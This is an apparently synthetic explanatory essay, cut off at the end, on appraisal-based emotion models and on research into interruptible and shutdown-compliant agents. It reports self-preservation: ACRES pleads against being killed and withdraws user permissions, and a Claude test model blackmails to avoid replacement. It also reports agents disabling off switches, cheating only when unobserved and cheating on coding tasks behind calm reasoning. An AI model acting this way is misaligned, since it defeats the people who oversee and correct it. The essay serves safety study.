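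The psychologist Nico Frijda described emotions as having control precedence, meaning that once they arise, they take priority over other activity. An agent should switch tasks when an event affects something more important than what it is doing, and should at least be distracted when the two matter equally. This is close to Simon's interrupt, but an appraisal contains more than the single number that CogAff calls insistence, because it also records why the event matters and whether the agent can do anything about it. Gratch and Marsella, in *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems*, argue that appraisal theory can therefore guide the design of complex cognitive systems in general.

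### ACRES, a database program with concerns of its own

In the 1980s Swagerman, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, implemented Frijda's theory in a program called ACRES. It answered queries about a database and had several "concerns", or lasting needs. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, by Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, lists them in order of importance: staying alive, prompt input, accurate input, varied input, doing what the user asks, and turning debugging messages on or off.

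Serving the user ranked fifth among ACRES's priorities. When a user typed slowly or kept repeating a command, ACRES printed complaints in capital letters. If the user didn't improve, it withdrew permission to change the database and later permission to read it. To end a session, the user had to type "kill" twice, and ACRES always answered the first "kill" with a plea to continue. In the sample session, the user then typed an unrelated command, and ACRES kept printing pleas.

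Moffat and colleagues count that last response as a success because a new demand failed to displace the program's most important concern. For someone trying to control the program, it is a warning, because control precedence favours whichever concern the designer ranked highest, and here that was the program's own survival. The second "kill" ended the session, so this concern could delay a shutdown but not prevent it.

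Moffat and colleagues also found several faults:

- ACRES could be "angry" one minute and "happy" the next, because it had almost no memory.
- It could praise a user for typing quickly and scold the same user for being boring, both at once.
- It couldn't treat one situation as more urgent than another, and it always responded to a given situation in the same way.
- It couldn't tell whether its actions had worked, so it had no reason to try a different plan.

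Moffat and colleagues traced the contradictory messages to the planner, which worked in isolation. One concern would send it a goal, and the others had no access to the plan until it was finished. The researchers proposed letting every concern evaluate a plan as it is being built. In the delivery robot, a concern for staff's rules could then count against a route through the forbidden corridor before the robot set off. This would still be a soft constraint, because a higher-ranked concern could outweigh it.

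### EMA, step by step

Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, describe a more detailed model, which they built on Soar. Its name stands for "emotion and adaptation". It works in a cycle:

1. Perception, memory and planning all write to a shared record of past events, present facts and possible futures. The record includes how probable each future event is, how much the agent values each outcome, and which actions it intends.

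2. EMA appraises every item in the record at the same time. It asks whether the item is desirable, likely and expected, who caused it, whether the agent can control it, and whether something else might change it.

3. Each appraisal gets a label and an intensity. An undesirable event that may happen is labelled fear, and one that has happened is labelled sadness. The intensity of a threat depends on its likelihood multiplied by the value of the goal it threatens.

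4. The intensities of all appraisals with the same label add up to a mood between 0 and 1 for that label. EMA then adds this mood to each appraisal that has the label.

5. Among the appraisals that the agent's latest step of thinking used or changed, the one with the highest adjusted intensity determines how the agent copes.

6. Coping changes either the world or the record, and the cycle begins again.

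Marsella and Gratch illustrate this with a real incident. A pigeon flew through a window while they were filming actors, and within 2.6 seconds one actor appeared to go from surprise to fear, then to raising an umbrella against the bird, then to concern for it. In the simulation, the noise is unexpected, so the agent looks round and infers that the bird may attack. The bird is too close to hit, so the threat is uncontrollable and the agent backs away. The agent then has enough room to swing the umbrella, which makes the threat controllable, and its fear turns to anger.

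Scherer instead explains such sequences by proposing that people make their appraisals in a fixed order, so that they don't waste effort on the implications of an irrelevant event. In EMA, all the appraisals are fast and simultaneous, and the order emerges because some facts take longer to infer. The pigeon example can't show which explanation is right. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that models with several interacting processes can be adjusted to fit almost any sequence, and that they set the timing of each action in EMA by hand. Their simulation also responded with anger when the bird was hurt, whereas the actor seemed concerned for it.

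### The call to halt, as an obstacle and as a norm

EMA models how an individual reacts to events, so we have to infer its consequences for outside control. Suppose the delivery robot runs on EMA and a nurse calls "halt". The robot adds two predictions to its record: stopping will probably make the parcel late, and driving on will probably mean disobeying staff. It gives punctuality and obedience the same value, 0.8.

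Suppose also that the robot labels the delay as anger, because someone else is causing it, and the prospect of disobeying as fear. Its mood adds nothing on a quiet morning, but on a bad morning, when trolleys have repeatedly blocked its way, its mood contains 0.3 of anger and 0.1 of fear.

| Appraisal of the call | Likelihood × value | Quiet morning | Bad morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle: the parcel will be late | 0.75 × 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
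| Norm: the robot will disobey staff | 0.90 × 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

On the quiet morning, the robot copes with the risk of disobeying, which it can control by braking, so it stops. On the bad morning, it copes with the delay, and may drive round the nurse if there is room. The call, the parcel and the robot's values are the same on both mornings. The trolleys, which had nothing to do with the nurse, changed which problem the robot copes with.

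Coping matters even more for controllability when the robot can't act. An agent running EMA favors practical strategies, such as planning or asking for help, when it has control over the outcome. When it has little control, it changes its own goals, beliefs or attention instead. Suppose people often call "halt" while the robot is on a steep ramp, where it can't brake in time. The robot can then cope with its disobedience in several ways.

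| Coping strategy | What changes in the robot | Result for the person calling |
|---|---|---|
| Distancing | It values obedience less | Later calls have less weight |
| Wishful thinking | It lowers its estimate that it is disobeying | It treats a real order as doubtful |
| Suppressing information | It stops monitoring for the event | It may not notice the next call |
| Resignation | It drops the goal of obeying | Calls lose their force |

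If each episode of distancing lowers the value of obedience by a tenth, two episodes reduce it from 0.8 to 0.65. The norm's intensity then falls from 0.72 to 0.58, below the delay's 0.60, and the robot may keep driving even on a quiet morning when it could easily stop. Wishful thinking can have the same effect after one episode. If the robot lowers its estimate of the likelihood that it is disobeying from 0.9 to 0.7, the norm's intensity drops to 0.56.

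These strategies can also help the nurse. If she blocks the only way through, the robot may cope by giving the parcel less importance. Anyone who wants a rule to last would therefore have to exempt the rule, and the beliefs and monitoring it depends on, from coping. EMA has no such exemption because it is meant to reproduce how people cope, which includes lowering their standards and talking themselves out of believing bad news.

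### Appraisal in Soar

Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) argue in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* that an agent needs appraisals even for ordinary tasks. To decide what to attend to, for example, it must first estimate which events are sudden or relevant to its goal. Their Soar agent implements 11 of Scherer's 16 appraisal variables and computes their values as it perceives, attends, interprets and acts.

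The agent chooses what to attend to by a weighted random draw in which more extreme appraisals have more weight. A call to halt would therefore usually win attention because it is sudden, but it could lose by chance. Once the agent attends to an event, it calculates the intensity of its reaction:

$$I = [(1-P)(1-D) + P D]\;\bar{a}$$

Here *P* is how probable the agent considered its prediction, *D* is how far the event departs from that prediction, and *ā* is the average of the other numeric appraisals, with those that can be negative counted at half their size. The part in square brackets measures surprise. If the other appraisals average 0.5, a call to halt has an intensity of 0.45 when the robot was 90% sure of a clear run, and 0.05 when it was 90% sure that the call would come. An agent that people routinely stop would therefore react less and less to being stopped.

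A reaction also affects the agent's mood, which moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion in each cycle and otherwise decays by 1%. Mood and emotion combine into a feeling. When the agent has had to take a detour and feels that things are going badly, it may abandon its goal, with a probability that rises steeply with the intensity of the feeling.

Marinier and colleagues tested the agent in five grid mazes, with 1,000 trials in each. In the first four, the exit was 44 moves away. Walls along the path in the second maze distracted the agent and slowed it down. The third maze required one detour and the fourth required four. The agent sometimes gave up in both, although it could have reached the exit. The fifth maze had no route to the exit. The agent's feelings were mostly negative in this maze, and it gave up slightly sooner than in the fourth.

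The results show that a general signal of how things are going can stop an agent from pursuing a hopeless goal forever, but not that this requires emotion. Marinier and colleagues say that other methods could produce the same behaviour, and they had no comparable system to test against. Giving up would help an overseer only if the agent gave up the right goal. A robot that keeps running into closed doors might abandon the delivery, but it might equally abandon the search for a permitted route.

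Marinier and Laird had already used an agent's feelings as its reward in *Emotion-driven reinforcement learning* (2008), reinforcing choices that led to good feelings and discouraging those that led to bad ones. The agent received this reward throughout the maze, so it learned faster than an agent rewarded only at the exit. But if the delivery robot appraised being stopped as bad for its goal, the same method would punish it for every halt, even if the staff were pleased. It could learn to avoid the corridors where nurses tend to call.

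### Byrnes on which goals come to dominate

In EMA, designers specify what the agent values. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible brain-like AI, asks where such values would come from in a system that learns most of what it knows. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two parts. A large learning part, including the cortex, builds plans and knowledge over a lifetime. A smaller steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains built-in reactions to things such as pain, food and other people.

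On this account, the learning part of the brain keeps producing thoughts, and the brain scores them. It tends to pursue thoughts that score well and drop the rest. Learning spreads the scores to similar thoughts, so a plan that resembles something rewarding also comes to seem attractive. Goals that repeatedly score well come to dominate, whether or not they are what the built-in reactions evolved to promote.

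Byrnes uses involuntary attention to explain why a brain that drops unpleasant thoughts can still worry. An itch or anxiety can hold a person's attention on its object, however unpleasant the thought is. This resembles CogAff's perturbance, except that built-in circuits cause it directly. If Byrnes is right, engineers could build in a reaction that forces an AI to attend to a human voice. Whether the AI then obeyed would depend on how it scored the thought of obeying.

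Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex's organisation is learned, and the more of it is built in, the less Byrnes's two-part division explains. Sloman would also dispute the single score, because he denies that every motive aims at a reward. Byrnes could reply that Sloman's motive generators are themselves built-in reactions, but this would make his account harder to test. His argument also applies only to AI that learns in the way he describes. Language models first learn to predict human text, so they may acquire humanlike goals and reactions by imitation, without a steering part to produce them.

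### Appraisal as permission to act unasked

Appraisal has recently been proposed again, this time for personal assistants that run all day. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that current agents mostly handle what to do once someone has given them a task. The earlier question, which he calls the activation problem, is whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent at a given moment.

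In Ferreira's example, an assistant receives a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, the alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarise the messages later. But if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first. A fixed rule such as "always report critical warnings" wouldn't account for this, so Ferreira wants the assistant to appraise each event in light of the user's commitments, condition and permissions. He uses emotional terms only to describe this function and doesn't claim that the assistant would feel anything.

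The assistant would act under a mandate that the user can revoke, whereas ACRES gets its authority from its own ranking of concerns. The assistant's owner would also keep the power to shut it down. Appraisal sets the assistant's priorities, but separate constraints limit what it may do. The delivery robot would therefore still be banned from the corridor even if a late parcel made that route more attractive.

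Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The appraisal itself may be the hard part. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 298 studies, lists calculating appraisal variables among the field's unsolved difficulties. A mistaken appraisal can also be hard to notice. If the assistant wrongly stays silent, its user may never learn that there was anything to decide.

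### Emotion-like representations in language models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found something with a function similar to an appraisal mechanism inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although nobody designed such a mechanism for the language models behind today's agents. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion, and recorded the activity inside its network as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

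These vectors respond to what a situation means. When a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, though only a number in the message had changed. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a vector to its activity while it runs. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the chess scale, an activity otherwise chosen half the time would then be chosen 77% or 15% of the time, respectively.

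Steering also changed behaviour that matters for control. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised this rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely uses blackmail.

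In another test, the model faced programming tasks it could complete only by cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a cheat. The rate of cheating went from about 5% to about 70% across the range of steering strengths. In some cases, when steered towards desperation, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a reader would have seen no sign of the pressure.

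These experiments show that certain internal patterns influence what the model does. Anthropic says explicitly that they do not show that the model feels anything. The patterns differ from EMA's mood because they mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently processing or about to write. If the model writes a story, they reflect the characters' emotions. The model would have to recover any lasting state from earlier text.

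*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports part of the same pattern in emotion vectors extracted from two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main dimension along which the vectors varied correlated with how pleasant the emotions are, at up to 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. This is weak evidence about behaviour because even a simple model of word meanings might arrange emotions this way, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out.

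Suppressing negative emotions doesn't reliably make a model safer. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed some hesitation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that an emotion's effect doesn't steadily grow with its intensity, and that some emotions improved both performance and safety.

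Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors instead, and looking more closely at what the model is doing when the "desperate" vector surges. This could catch cases where the written reasoning looks calm. Anthropic warns that a model trained not to express emotion might learn to hide the pattern rather than lose it. Monitoring would then work less well.

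## Reinforcement learners that do not learn to avoid being interrupted

An agent without appraisals or moods can still learn, from reward alone, to avoid the people who stop it. A reinforcement learner comes to prefer actions that lead to more reward in the long run. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Many such agents keep a table of values, in which the entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*.

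*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers valued the outdoor work more.

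An agent can learn to avoid being interrupted without knowing what a stop button is. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent may lock a door while exploring, get a longer trial and more reward, and so learn to lock people out. Simon expected learning to change which stimuli can interrupt an organism, but this agent learns to prevent the stimulus from occurring.

### Interruptions as a change of policy

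Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. Their definition has three parts:

- The initiation function *I* determines when an interruption should start. For the delivery robot, it could be 1 when a nurse calls "halt" and 0 otherwise.
- The number *θ*, between 0 and 1, sets how likely the agent is to apply an interruption once *I* calls for one.
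- The interruption policy *π*<sup>INT</sup> chooses the actions during the interruption, such as pulling over.

If *π* is the agent's own policy and *h* is the history so far, the probability that the agent takes action *a* at time *t* is

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + [1 - \theta_t I(h)]\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Suppose a nurse calls, *θ* is 0.9, and the robot's own policy would pull over 2% of the time. The robot pulls over with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 90.2%. It drives on the other 9.8% of the time, even though it has registered the call, because *θ* is part of the agent and doesn't describe how often people call.

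An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for any *I* and any interruption policy, under some schedule that raises *θ* towards 1. Such an agent ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them.

The reason for starting *θ* below 1 is exploration. If a nurse always stopped the robot at the same door, it could never learn what lies beyond. The proofs require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its rate of random exploration, *ε*, falls to zero. One schedule that works is

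$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* counts the agent's visits to the situation and the constants *c* and *c′* lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the agent explores without interruption is then at least *cc′*/*n*. The sum of 1/*n* grows without limit, so the agent never stops trying each action.

With *c′* set to 1, the robot applies 90% of interruptions after 100 visits to a spot and 99% after 10,000. Another schedule, *θ* = 1 − *c′*/log *t*, reaches 90% after about 22,000 time steps but 99% only after about 10<sup>43</sup>. These schedules are slow because they allow for someone who interrupts at every step, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A smaller *c′* makes the robot more responsive early on. But designers who need it to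 respond to every interruption from the start would have to set *θ* to 1 and give up the general guarantee that it learns the task fully.

### One interrupted trip, two updates

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways of updating the table of values. After the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and reaches situation *s′*, they change its estimate as follows:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

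$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The only difference is that Q-learning uses the best action available in *s′*, while Sarsa uses *a′*, the action the agent actually takes there.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where the long way is worth 7. The short way leads into a corridor, where driving on earns 10. Nurses stop the robot on half its trips through the corridor, and it then pulls over, arrives late and earns 2. The learning rate *α* is 0.3 and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9. When a nurse first stops the robot, it already has accurate values for a world without interruptions.

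| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the short way before the trip | 9 | 9 |
| Next action used in the update | Drive on (the best) | Pull over (the one taken) |
| Value of that action | 10 | 2 |
| Reward so far plus discounted value | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Value of the short way after the trip | 9 + 0.3 × (9 − 9) = 9 | 9 + 0.3 × (1.8 − 9) = 6.84 |
| Preferred route next time | Short way | Long way |

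One interruption is enough to make the Sarsa robot prefer the long way. Over many trips, its average value for the short way approaches 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), or 5.4. It would prefer the long way if nurses stopped it on more than about 28% of its trips through the corridor.

The Q-learning robot also records that pulling over earns only 2, but this low value doesn't spread back to the junction because the robot could have driven on, which is worth more. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the exploration conditions and that standard Sarsa is not. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it was made to take. For the delivery robot, that action is nearly always "drive on".

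Safe interruptibility preserves people's ability to stop the robot, but it doesn't teach the robot why they stopped it. The Q-learning robot keeps entering the corridor, so nurses have to keep stopping it. Even if they do so because the corridor is full of patients, the robot never learns to stay out. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function, so interruptions don't need to teach the agent anything.

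### Which algorithms disable the switch?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network learners in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the way it crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends at step 100. It can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that an uninterrupted run scores 42 by the direct route and 38 with the detour to the button. An interrupted run scores −100, so the direct route averages −29.

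A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But Leike and colleagues first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the agent performed, not the one it had proposed. Learning from the proposed action would also remove the protection in the delivery robot. If its log recorded "drive on" whenever a nurse made it pull over, the value of driving on would fall to 6 and the value of the short way to 5.4, and the Q-learning robot would avoid the corridor too.

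Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on the objective its algorithm optimises. An evolution strategy they tested, which evaluates whole policies by the total reward they collect, learned to disable the off switch.

In another of their tests, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the agent cheated in simulation. The evolution strategy produced an agent that cheated only in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor always caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning result arguably preferable, although that agent earned less, because it exposes the flaw in the reward.

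Ignoring changes to one's actions can also be harmful. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but afterwards many of its moves became random. The Q-learning agent drank it because it valued the rest of the route as if it could still follow its policy. The agents trained with the evolution strategy and standard Sarsa avoided the whisky.

### When several agents learn together

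An agent can also learn from other agents' interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he no longer dares to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

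Their criterion for several learners requires that interruptions leave the agents able to explore enough and don't affect how an agent updates its values after a given situation and set of actions. Agents using Q-learning can meet this criterion if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they observe only their own.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. Suppose the second agent explores by choosing at random on 20% of turns and otherwise chooses 1. The first agent then scores 10% of the time when it chooses 0. If interruptions also force the second agent to choose 1 on 90% of turns, that rate falls to 1%. The first agent can't detect that interruptions caused the drop, so it learns a lower value for 0.

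The remedy is to tell all the agents when any of them has been interrupted and to discard those steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding them doesn't bias learning under their model, although Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted experience can. The proof covers agents that store their values in tables. A neural network might still overfit the situations that interruptions push it into.

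### Handing control back to a drone

Even if an agent learns nothing undesirable from interruptions, it may perform badly when it regains control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated drones that had to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft. Each drone received incomplete and delayed information, so it relied on a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. During an override, a supervisor steered the drone while the network kept updating its memory.

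The researchers ran flights in pairs with the same starting conditions and random seed, one with an override and one without. They used several supervisors, including one that avoided traffic, one that flew straight ahead and one that steered towards danger. Overrides of one or two seconds caused roughly 15% to 30% of flights to fail when the paired flight without an override succeeded, depending on the supervisor and the duration. In a separate test, one continuous two-second override caused 48% of flights to fail in this way, compared with about 30% for four half-second overrides.

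Part of the harm came from the drone's altered memory. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted flight, without moving the drone, collisions increased by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse because it also removed useful information.

Conrad and colleagues then built three networks that receive the action they last proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor replaced it. Collisions after overrides fell from 15% to 4–6%, and failures caused by overrides fell from 23% to 7–14%. When a person took over, such failures fell from about 65% to 21–25%. That trial involved only one person and 40 flights per network, and all the flights were simulated. One of the three networks did little better than the original when a supervisor consistently took over near other aircraft.

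These results matter for controllability because an overseer who expects a crash after handing back control may hesitate to intervene, as Adam does. But the study did not test whether drones learn to avoid overrides. Overrides came at random times in training, so the drones could not avoid them. If traffic had triggered the overrides, the drones might have learned to avoid the situations that led to them.

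### The off-switch game

The agent described so far has no reason to want to be interrupted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent can have such a reason if it wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is, because it then learns something useful from the person's decision to stop it.

The robot has a plan whose value to the person is *U*. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off. Let *p*(*U*) be the probability that the person allows a plan of value *U*. The robot's incentive to wait is

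$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,p(U)\,U\,] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the delivery robot plans to drive through a crowded ward. It estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to the nurse and a 20% chance that it is worth −30, so driving on has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits for the nurse to decide and she always judges correctly, she lets it drive only when the result would be good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot therefore gains 6 in expected value by leaving its off switch alone.

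The next table varies the robot's confidence and the nurse's reliability. When she errs, she stops a good plan or allows a bad one.

| Robot's estimate that the plan is harmful | Value of driving on | Value of waiting, nurse never errs | Value of waiting, nurse errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 43% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 3% |
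| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its own judgment therefore defers only to a person who never errs. This can be the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that underestimates the nurse's judgment will also stop her from switching it off.

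Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it less able to choose useful actions. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

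### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument fails when a programming error makes the robot uncertain about the wrong things. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In one robot in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot still doesn't know which case applies, but it values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1. It therefore takes the risky action even when the person orders it to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the game can otherwise yield.

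Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when such assumptions have failed. He finds that a robot hard-coded to obey shutdown orders does better, because the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

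Hard-coding fails, however, if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a path where the order can't take effect, because it then chooses that path in advance. Giving the robot as much reward for a shutdown as it would have received by continuing doesn't reliably prevent this, because even a tiny benefit from the other path makes it worth taking.

### Foreseeing an interruption

Safe interruptibility doesn't address planning to avoid interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes it as the requirement that an interrupted agent must not learn to avoid future interruptions. A planner can avoid an interruption without ever having been interrupted. If the delivery robot has the nurses' timetable and a model of what they do, it can predict that they will stop it in the short corridor on half its trips, calculate that the short way is worth 5.4, and take the long way on its first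 day. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore adds a separate requirement that an agent should not try to prevent shutdown requests.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that one idealised planner, too demanding for any real computer, can be safely interruptible. They offer it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But the proof treats interruptions as changes to the agent's policy rather than as events in the world it plans for. A robot that can model nurses, buttons and its own hardware may treat interruptions as part of that world.

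Designers could make the delivery robot plan as if nobody will ever stop it. It would then take the short route, but fail to prepare for stops that people want it to expect. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to get an agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night to put its work in order beforehand without trying to prevent the shutdown.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. A switch that cuts power to the delivery robot's wheels would work whatever values the robot had learned. But if a nurse had to be beside the robot to use the switch, a robot that planned around the timetable could still stay away from nurses.

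## Language-model agents: scoring memories and ranking requests

Most orders to the software agents of 2026 arrive as text, so unlike a power switch, they have no effect until a large language model has read them. A model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. Ordinary software around it, the scaffold, makes it an agent by running a loop:

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt from instructions, recent history and stored memories. The prompt has to fit the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at one step.
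2. The model produces text, which may contain a tool call, such as a request to open a web page or delete a file.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
4. The loop starts again, and continues until the model makes no more tool calls.

The scaffold determines which memories go into the prompt, which waiting request the model handles first, and when new input can interrupt current work. A rule or an order to stop can get lost at any of these points, before the model has weighed it against other considerations.

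### A standing rule against recent events

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village in which a language model controls the inhabitants. Each inhabitant keeps a log of everything it perceives. The log is far too long for a prompt, so the scaffold gives every memory a score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1\,\text{recency} + \alpha_2\,\text{importance} + \alpha_3\,\text{relevance}$$

Recency is 0.995 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the number of hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the memory is new. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The scaffold rescales each component so that the lowest value among all memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with equal weights. The top-ranked memories that fit go into the prompt. According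 to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

Unlike ACT-R's activation, this score includes a term for importance, but an important rule can still rank below less important memories. Suppose a language model plans the delivery robot's routes, and at 9 a.m. staff told it to keep the robot out of the pharmacy corridor. At 5 p.m. the robot needs a route to Ward 6, and the prompt has room for two memories.

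| Memory | Last retrieved | Importance | Relevance before scaling | Scaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward 6 has rung about the late parcel | Just now | 7 | 0.7 | 1 + 0.75 + 0.8 | 2.55 |
| A porter says the pharmacy corridor is quickest | 1 hour ago | 5 | 0.8 | 0.87 + 0.5 + 1 | 2.37 |
| Keep out of the pharmacy corridor | 8 hours ago | 9 | 0.6 | 0 + 1 + 0.6 | 1.60 |
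| A visitor said hello | 2 hours ago | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 + 0 + 0 | 0.75 |

The scaffold leaves out the rule, although the model rated it the most important of the four. When the model then chooses a route, its context includes the late parcel and the porter's tip but not the ban.

The rule missed first place mainly because recency was rescaled. Its recency was 0.96 and the newest memory's was 1, but rescaling changed these values to 0 and 1. With unscaled recency, the rule would have scored 2.56 and ranked first. The gap also grows over time, because retrieving a memory makes it count as recent again, while the recency of a rule that isn't retrieved keeps falling.

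The importance rating may not reflect how much a rule matters. The model is prompted to rate how poignant a memory is, from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up), so it might give a dull but binding instruction a 3.

*UXAgent* (2025), a system that simulates people testing websites, multiplies the score by a weight for the type of memory. If rules had a weight of 1.5, the pharmacy ban would score 2.40 and enter the prompt ahead of the porter's tip. Higher-scoring memories could still keep the ban out, unless the scaffold copies the rules into every prompt.

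*Generative Agents* also uses importance as a trigger. When the importance ratings of an agent's latest events add up to more than 150, the agent stops to reflect. The scaffold gives the model the 100 most recent memories and prompts it for three questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and has the model draw general conclusions, which the scaffold adds to the log. The villagers reflected two or three times a day. Like the drives in Simon's theory, the total builds up until it crosses a threshold, but either many small events or a few large ones can trigger reflection.

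### Relevance first, salience second

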